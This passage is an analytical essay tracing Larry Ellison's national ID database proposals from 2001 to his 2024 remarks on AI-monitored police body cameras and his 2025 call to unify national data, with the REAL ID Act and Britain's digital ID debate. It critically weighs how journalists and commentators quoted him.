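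Section 1514 of the U.S. Congress' *Homeland Security Act of 2002* (2002), which Bush signed on 25 November 2002, says that nothing in the law may be read as authorizing "a national identification system or card". The rule was still in the US Code in 2019, under *National identification system not authorized* (2019). Because it mentions a "system" as well as a card, it would probably cover a database like Ellison's if the purpose were to identify everyone in the country. The rule prevents officials from citing the Homeland Security Act as their authority for a national ID, but it does not ban one, and Congress remained free to authorize one in another law.

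### Ellison's versions of 2002

In 2002 Ellison talked less about a card and more about the database. In the April broadcast Jeffrey Rosen, who had interviewed him, described a card tied to a central database of prints, which officials at airports and borders could use to run background checks. Rosen said a check might turn up an arrest warrant or show that someone was a "deadbeat dad", a father who has not paid child support. Rosen was summarizing, so the second example may not be Ellison's own. If it was, his plan already included the function creep that critics feared.

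Rosen, drawing on Stanford law professor Lawrence Lessig, also warned that if the prints were stored centrally instead of on the cards, the police could dust for fingerprints after a protest, run them against the whole file and learn who had been there.

In August Ellison said, as he had in the Journal, that he was not suggesting a new card. According to Techdirt's *Ellison Still Talking About National ID Database*, he wanted to put existing forms of ID into a national database. The FBI or a similar agency would use it to monitor "all the people that we think are bad guys". Techdirt objected that such a database would be a single point of failure.

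In the Playboy interview that followed in September, Ellison asked for a common standard for existing documents and "a single merged database". He admitted to Sheff that intelligence could "absolutely" be abused, but he thought the government had "a damn good record of using information". He did not mention the misuse that the General Accounting Office had found in the FBI's crime database.

Within a year, Ellison had gone from saying "we need a national ID card" to proposing no new card. The card had drawn the most hostility. He kept the central database, the part that Oracle sold, almost unchanged. Hoechst's testimony that one merged database was a poor idea seems to have had no effect on him.

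### From linked licenses to the REAL ID Act

The United States improved the driver's license instead. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents the state officials who issue licenses, met the same week as the Los Angeles Times report to work on common standards. Its spokesman called the license a "de facto ID card, like it or not". The group's top priority was a system that would link all the states' records.

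The association announced its plan in mid-January 2002. Linda Lewis, its chief executive, told Government Executive that the new network would build on two computer systems that federal law already required, one for vehicles and one for commercial drivers. To link their databases, the states would need another $100 million over five years and a federal mandate letting the association set standards. One aim was to stop drivers from hiding a bad record behind an out-of-state license. Supporters added that a license could expire automatically with its holder's visa.

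Senator Richard Durbin of Illinois backed the plan, but the administration said only that it was looking at it. The ACLU's *Coalition Letter to President Bush* (2002), sent in February, called the plan an attempt to create a national ID "through the bureaucratic back door". At a hearing Durbin held in April, the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *A License to Break the Law?* (2002), the conservative Free Congress Foundation urged senators to offer states a choice of security measures because it feared that a uniform standard could lead to a national ID.

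The idea returned in 2004, when the 9/11 Commission recommended federal standards for identification. In *Recommendations in the 9/11 Commission Report*, the ACLU predicted that a national ID was more likely to evolve from existing documents such as driver's licenses than to come from a direct vote in Congress. The REAL ID Act followed in May 2005. Its sponsor, Representative James Sensenbrenner, wanted to deny licenses to illegal immigrants. He said, in a remark archived by EPIC, that the nineteen hijackers had obtained 63 valid licenses.

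Under the Act, a state license counts for federal purposes such as boarding a plane only if the state meets certain standards. The state must verify the applicant's documents with the offices that issued them, take a photograph and put machine-readable data on the card. It must also keep a database of its drivers and give other states electronic access to it.

Like Ellison's plan, the law calls for uniform licenses that are harder to forge. But it does not require a thumbprint, and each state keeps its own records, which the law does not merge with warrants, immigration files or intelligence. REAL ID goes further than Ellison's proposal in guarding against false documents at the licensing office, but it gives a guard much less information about a person he has identified. The Transportation Security Administration compares passengers' names with watch lists under a separate program.

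There is no good reason to credit Ellison with the law. Congress had considered biometric licenses in 1990, more than a decade before he went on television, and the administrators and Sensenbrenner had their own aims.

REAL ID was also slow to take effect. Many states objected to the cost and the privacy risks, and the federal government repeatedly postponed enforcement. In *Senate Report 111-104* (2009), the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs recommended a bill to repeal the license provisions and better protect the personal information that states collect, but the bill never became law. Airport enforcement began on 7 May 2025, almost twenty years after Bush signed the Act. Travelers without a compliant license can still show a passport.

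## Ellison's AI surveillance remarks since 2024 and the link to 2001

In September 2024, eight months before airports began to enforce the REAL ID Act, Ellison described a system that would watch people instead of checking their papers. He was Oracle's chairman and chief technology officer, no longer its chief executive, and he was answering questions for an hour at the company's Financial Analyst Meeting. Analysts advise investors on a company's prospects, so Ellison had a strong incentive to make his products sound finished and the demand for them large. Oracle did not respond when Hetzner (2024) requested clarification for the Fortune article *Larry Ellison predicts rise of the modern surveillance state*.

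He described AI surveillance, in which software monitors camera feeds or records and raises alerts. 404 Media's *Larry Ellison's AI-Powered Surveillance Dystopia Is Already Here*, published on 17 September 2024, reproduced long passages of his answer.

### A body camera that never stops recording

Ellison started with schools, where he said AI cameras would recognize anyone who did not belong on campus and "immediately alert someone". He then turned to police body cameras, which he said Oracle had completely redesigned as two lenses on a vest, attached to the officer's smartphone. He put the price at $70, compared with $7,000 for a normal body camera, though he prefaced the second figure with "I don't know".

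The officer cannot turn this camera off. An officer who needs the bathroom says "Oracle, I need two minutes", and one going to lunch with friends can ask for an hour of privacy. "The truth is, we don't really turn it off," Ellison told the analysts. The camera keeps recording, but nobody can view that footage without a court order. The video goes to police headquarters, where AI monitors it constantly. If it detects a problem, an alarm goes off and the sheriff, the chief or another suitable person gets a report.

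Ellison did not make clear whether the AI would keep watching during the private periods. If it stopped, an officer could ask for privacy just before beating someone and no alarm would sound, although a judge could later order the recording opened. If it kept watching, the officer at lunch would have privacy from his colleagues but not from the AI. 404 Media assumed that Oracle would in effect be listening all along, and objected that the company, not a public police department, would hold and analyze the footage.

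Ellison's example was the killing of Tyre Nichols, whom five police officers beat to death in Memphis in 2023. He said it could not happen under his system because the body cameras would be transmitting and everyone at headquarters would see it. He said the police "would be on their best behavior, because we're constantly watching and recording". His next sentence, which became famous, was "Citizens will be on their best behavior, because we're constantly recording and reporting everything". He then called the record "unimpeachable", mentioned the cameras in police cars, and returned to Memphis and the supervision of officers.

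Ellison's line about citizens was one sentence in a passage about police brutality. It is still striking that he volunteered it, because he presented the constant recording of the public as a benefit. He did not explain what the software would report about a citizen or what would happen to that person afterwards. The alerts he described in detail concerned violent officers, intruders in schools and people who might have started a forest fire.

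Some of this context disappeared as the quotation spread. Business Insider reported the remarks first, and Naked Capitalism's *Larry Ellison’s Dark Vision for OUR Future* later reproduced part of its report. That version omits the sentence about the police being on *their* best behavior, so Ellison goes directly from saying that AI will supervise every police officer to citizens' best behavior. Business Insider also listed doorbell cameras among the feeds that AI would analyze. The passages in 404 Media don't mention doorbells, so that detail may come from another part of the hour or from the reporter's summary.

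Ellison also wanted drones to replace police cars in high-speed chases, since a drone could follow the fleeing car. An autonomous drone that spotted a forest fire would drop down and look for a person nearby, who might be an arsonist or a careless camper.

### Would people behave better?

Jason Koebler, who wrote the 404 Media article, replied that all of these ideas already existed in some form and that many had not measurably reduced crime. He agreed with Ellison that police officers turning off their body cameras is a well-documented problem. But he reported that academics had found no consistent improvement in behavior when the cameras were on, partly because many officers caught on camera being brutal faced no severe consequences.

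Hetzner had similar doubts and gave two examples. Derek Chauvin killed George Floyd in Minneapolis in daylight while someone filmed him for more than nine minutes, though Chauvin may not have known about the camera. In Miami, officer Danny Torres used excessive force on the football player Tyreek Hill during a traffic stop, and his colleagues' body cameras recorded it.

Both cases are evidence against the idea that recording alone deters violence. They are weaker evidence against Ellison's live alarm, which is meant to bring in a supervisor while the violence is still going on. Nine minutes is enough time for a police chief to radio the officers. The alarm would help only if the software could tell a beating from a difficult but lawful arrest and the chief then intervened.

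The software would also have to raise few false alarms. Even at one per 100 hours of video, which would be quite good, a force with 1,000 officers on ten-hour shifts would get 100 false alarms per shift, and its supervisors would probably soon start ignoring them.

Koebler gave examples of mistakes by systems already in use. AI weapon detectors in schools had mistaken notebooks for weapons and missed real weapons. Police had responded automatically to false gunshot alerts, and facial recognition had misidentified Black men. In South Africa, critics said bias in AI-connected cameras was creating a "new Apartheid". These systems were mostly other companies' products and are now old, so the examples do not establish how accurate Oracle's system would be. But they are a good reason to doubt the word "unimpeachable", because even if a recording is hard to dispute, an alarm is only the software's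 interpretation of it.

Greater accuracy would not answer all of his objections. Police already send drones to calls in some places, and have used them to watch homeless encampments, house parties and someone "bouncing a ball against a garage". The drones may have identified these activities correctly, but a tool that police departments buy for emergencies is also easy to use on minor nuisances, a problem known as function creep. Better software also cannot fix the problem of access to the recordings. State laws differ on whether journalists and police accountability groups can obtain body camera footage, so constant recording may give the authorities a full view of the public while the public still sees little of what the police do.

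Hetzner compared Ellison's vision to China's social credit system. Both involve cameras and the expectation that people who are watched will conform, but Ellison did not propose to score citizens or deny them services.

### "Unify all of the national data"

Five months later, Ellison talked about records instead of cameras. On 12 February 2025, he spoke by video link with the former British prime minister Tony Blair at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. He complained that a government wanting to use AI had to gather its information from 3,000 databases. "We need to unify all of the national data," he said, and put it where an AI model could easily use it, "and then ask whatever question you like". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported the remarks two days later in *Larry Ellison wants the U.S. to ‘unify all the national data’*.

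Health care was Ellison's main example. He argued that with access to medical records, diagnostic data and citizens' genomes, AI could produce better treatments, diagnose disease earlier and lower costs. He also wanted AI to find fraud in government spending, and cited the misallocated funds that Elon Musk said he had uncovered as head of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project. Later that month, Naked Capitalism reported a further use in farming, where governments could predict crop yields and so increase food production. The data would include maps and information on agriculture and infrastructure. Neither report mentions Ellison proposing to use unified national data for policing.

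He did not rule it out either, and "whatever question you like" describes the system's purpose very broadly. Police could use the same database that a health ministry uses to study diabetes to find out which patients live on a given street, unless the system limits who may ask what. Ellison did not discuss such limits in the reported remarks.

He did raise privacy when discussing where the data should be kept. Countries worry about storing their citizens' data abroad, so he said each should have data centers on its own soil. That would help protect people from foreign governments but not from their own. It would also bring Oracle business, as Naked Capitalism pointed out.

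Combining the data in one database also makes it a more valuable target for hackers. Quiroz-Gutierrez recalled that hackers linked to the Chinese government had attacked the US Treasury only two months earlier. On security, Ellison argued that existing systems were "so primitive that a lot of people have been able to defeat them". He told Blair that Oracle would stop using passwords within the year and that "biometric logins are the future". He may well be right that one modern system is harder to break into than thousands of old ones, but a single breach of it could expose all the data instead of the contents of just one of 3,000 separate databases.

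Oracle's handling of personal data had also become an issue by then. In 2024 the company agreed to pay $115 million to settle a class action in California over its collection of people's data. The settlement was not a finding that Oracle broke the law. One of the plaintiffs was from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which said that Oracle claimed to have detailed files on 5 billion people.

### The Tony Blair Institute and Britain's digital ID

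Ellison's foundation was a major funder of the institute run by Blair, his interviewer. It had donated or pledged at least £257 million to the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change since 2021, according to *Inside the Tony Blair Institute* (Geoghegan and Bulman, 2025), an investigation that the New Statesman published on 24 September. Blair takes no salary from the institute. The Daily Mail, as quoted by Naked Capitalism, listed £36 million in 2022, £43 million in 2023 and a further £178 million to support governance work in Africa. Those sums also come to £257 million, so more than two thirds of the total was probably meant for Africa.

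In Dubai, Ellison said Britain's National Health Service (NHS) had "an incredible amount of population data" but that it was too fragmented. Two weeks later, the institute described the country's data infrastructure as "fragmented and unfit for purpose" in a report on a proposed National Data Library. Geoghegan and Bulman also drew on interviews with 29 current and former staff, most anonymous. Some described joint retreats with Oracle and work that felt like "tech sales". A former senior adviser said the two organizations were "inseparable" on technology policy.

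The institute denied this. It said that it was separate from Oracle and did not advocate for the company's commercial interests. It also said that governments alone chose their suppliers. Its chief policy strategist said that donations were ringfenced and that there was no conflict of interest.

The timing of the data library report is weak evidence that Ellison dictated it, because Blair had already praised the idea of health records "stored in one place" in a 2022 video for Oracle, and in May 2024 the institute called for a "single front door" to NHS data. The staff's accounts are better evidence of Oracle's influence, though they are hard to check. The institute clearly had some influence on the government, since Labour's ten-year plan for the NHS adopted both of its main proposals on health data, the single front door and hosting the data outside the NHS. But the host was to be Wellcome,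 a medical research charity, not Oracle.

One former employee worried that governments that took the institute's advice would be trapped in Oracle services that were "initially free but will start charging in future". Critics of Ellison's free software raised much the same concern in 2001.

The British government's plan for digital ID brought these connections to wider attention. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced the national scheme in late September 2025, 48 hours after the institute published a report calling for one. Downing Street said the ID would be compulsory only for right-to-work checks, at least for now. The institute's report described a future system linking Home Office data with tax, benefits, the NHS and local government. Nearly three million people signed a petition against the government's plan, which forced a parliamentary debate.

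Carole Cadwalladr used Ellison's camera remark in this dispute. Writing for The Nerve in early December 2025, she argued that nobody had to speculate about his views on mass data collection because he had said "all the quiet parts out loud", and she quoted his lines on supervising police officers and on citizens' best behavior. She called Blair an undeclared lobbyist for Ellison, which the institute's denials contradict. But she also wrote that Blair's "obsession with a national ID card goes back to the 90s". Ellison's foundation began funding the institute in 2021, so the funding cannot be the source of Blair's interest, but it did pay for a much larger organization to promote the idea.

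Michael Shellenberger went further in *Total Surveillance, Censorship, And Behavior Control Are Real Goals*, which Public published around the end of September 2025. He quoted Ellison's Dubai remarks on unifying data, then wrote that "In September" Ellison had made clear that he saw the power of centralized data in changing behavior. His evidence was the "best behavior" line. Readers would naturally take this to mean September 2025, after Dubai, but Ellison said it five months before Dubai, and he was talking about cameras, not merging records. The article also has Ellison saying that citizens will behave "because we're constantly watching", but in 404 Media's transcript the word "watching" is in the sentence about the police.

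Shellenberger's conclusion that control of the population is the real motive for digital ID therefore depends on joining two separate statements. Ellison did not say in either set of remarks that the purpose of unifying the data was to make people behave. It is still reasonable to worry about what a government could do with both the cameras and the data.

### The quotation's later life

Journalists also applied the remark to matters unrelated to police or ID. Ma (2025) wrote in *Larry Ellison once predicted ‘citizens will be on their best behavior’* (Fortune, 28 September) that the remark had "gained fresh relevance" because Oracle was about to help run TikTok's US business and oversee its algorithm and security. Oracle again did not immediately respond.

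Ellison does not seem to have made a new statement on surveillance in 2026 that attracted similar attention. In October, *Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison thinks AI could make us all rich* (Hale, 2026) covered his appearance at Oracle's AI World conference, where he predicted that AI would make the world "healthier and wealthier".

The 2024 line kept circulating, sometimes with a changed meaning. Ellison had been recommending the system to people who follow Oracle's shares, but by June 2026 TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison* was presenting the line as "a dire warning on the erosion of privacy". Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, a July 2026 essay, took the opposite view of his intentions. It argued that the real aim of AI surveillance is often social control, quoted Ellison, and concluded, "The chilling effects are the point." The essay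 is right that Ellison wanted people to act differently because cameras were on them. But a chilling effect usually means that people give up lawful things, such as going to a protest, and he did not say he wanted that.

### Commentators who bring in 2001

Few of these writers connected the remarks with Ellison's 2001 proposal. 404 Media, the Fortune articles from 2024 and 2025, and the New Statesman investigation did not mention it. Neither did Cadwalladr or Shellenberger, although both were writing about ID schemes. The omission is a little surprising, because the proposal had made Ellison notorious among privacy campaigners. One group named him "privacy villain of the week" in October 2001, according to *The Oracle of National ID Cards*.

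Naked Capitalism did look for the history behind Ellison's views, but it went back to Oracle's work for the CIA in the 1970s. It quoted a Gizmodo article that criticized the news site Vox for profiling Oracle without mentioning the agency. That early work is weak evidence of what Ellison himself wanted governments to do with the software, and the 2001 proposal would have been much better evidence.

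*Tony Blair*, a Democracy for Sale newsletter article from around the start of October 2025, explicitly links Ellison's 2001 proposal to his remarks on AI surveillance. Democracy for Sale wrote it with Daniel Howden of Lighthouse Reports as a follow-up to the New Statesman investigation, on which the two organisations had worked together. The article calls Ellison "a big fan" of digital IDs, citing the card he proposed in 2001. It then quotes his hope that AI and constant surveillance will put citizens on their "best behaviour", before turning to Starmer's announcement.

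Democracy for Sale's article uses the link to 2001 as evidence of a settled belief, and it also points to a commercial motive. Oracle had 185 active British government contracts, including a ten-year deal worth £710 million, and the article said the company "would be well placed" to connect the data behind a digital ID. It concluded that Ellison's influence over Blair should bar Blair from a leading role in UK technology policy. It is fair to infer from Oracle's contracts that the company could do the work, but the article does not report that the government had chosen it.

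The article also wrongly states that Ellison offered in 2001 to pay for the US government to make the cards, when he had offered only software. Two statements made 23 years apart are weak evidence of a settled belief, especially as Ellison had denied wanting a new card within weeks of proposing one. The Dubai remarks would have made a stronger link, because in them he again asked a government to merge its scattered records.

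*part two who tf am i working for*, from another newsletter, the Drey Dossier, cites Ellison's 2001 offer as evidence of opportunism. It describes him as stepping into a moment of national fear with a "perfectly timed" offer, and compares this with China's Golden Shield, a state surveillance project that the Chinese government had approved a few months earlier. Ellison certainly moved fast, but the comparison with China is weaker evidence. Ellison made his offer in response to the September 11 attacks, while Beijing approved its project before them, so the shared year does not connect the two.
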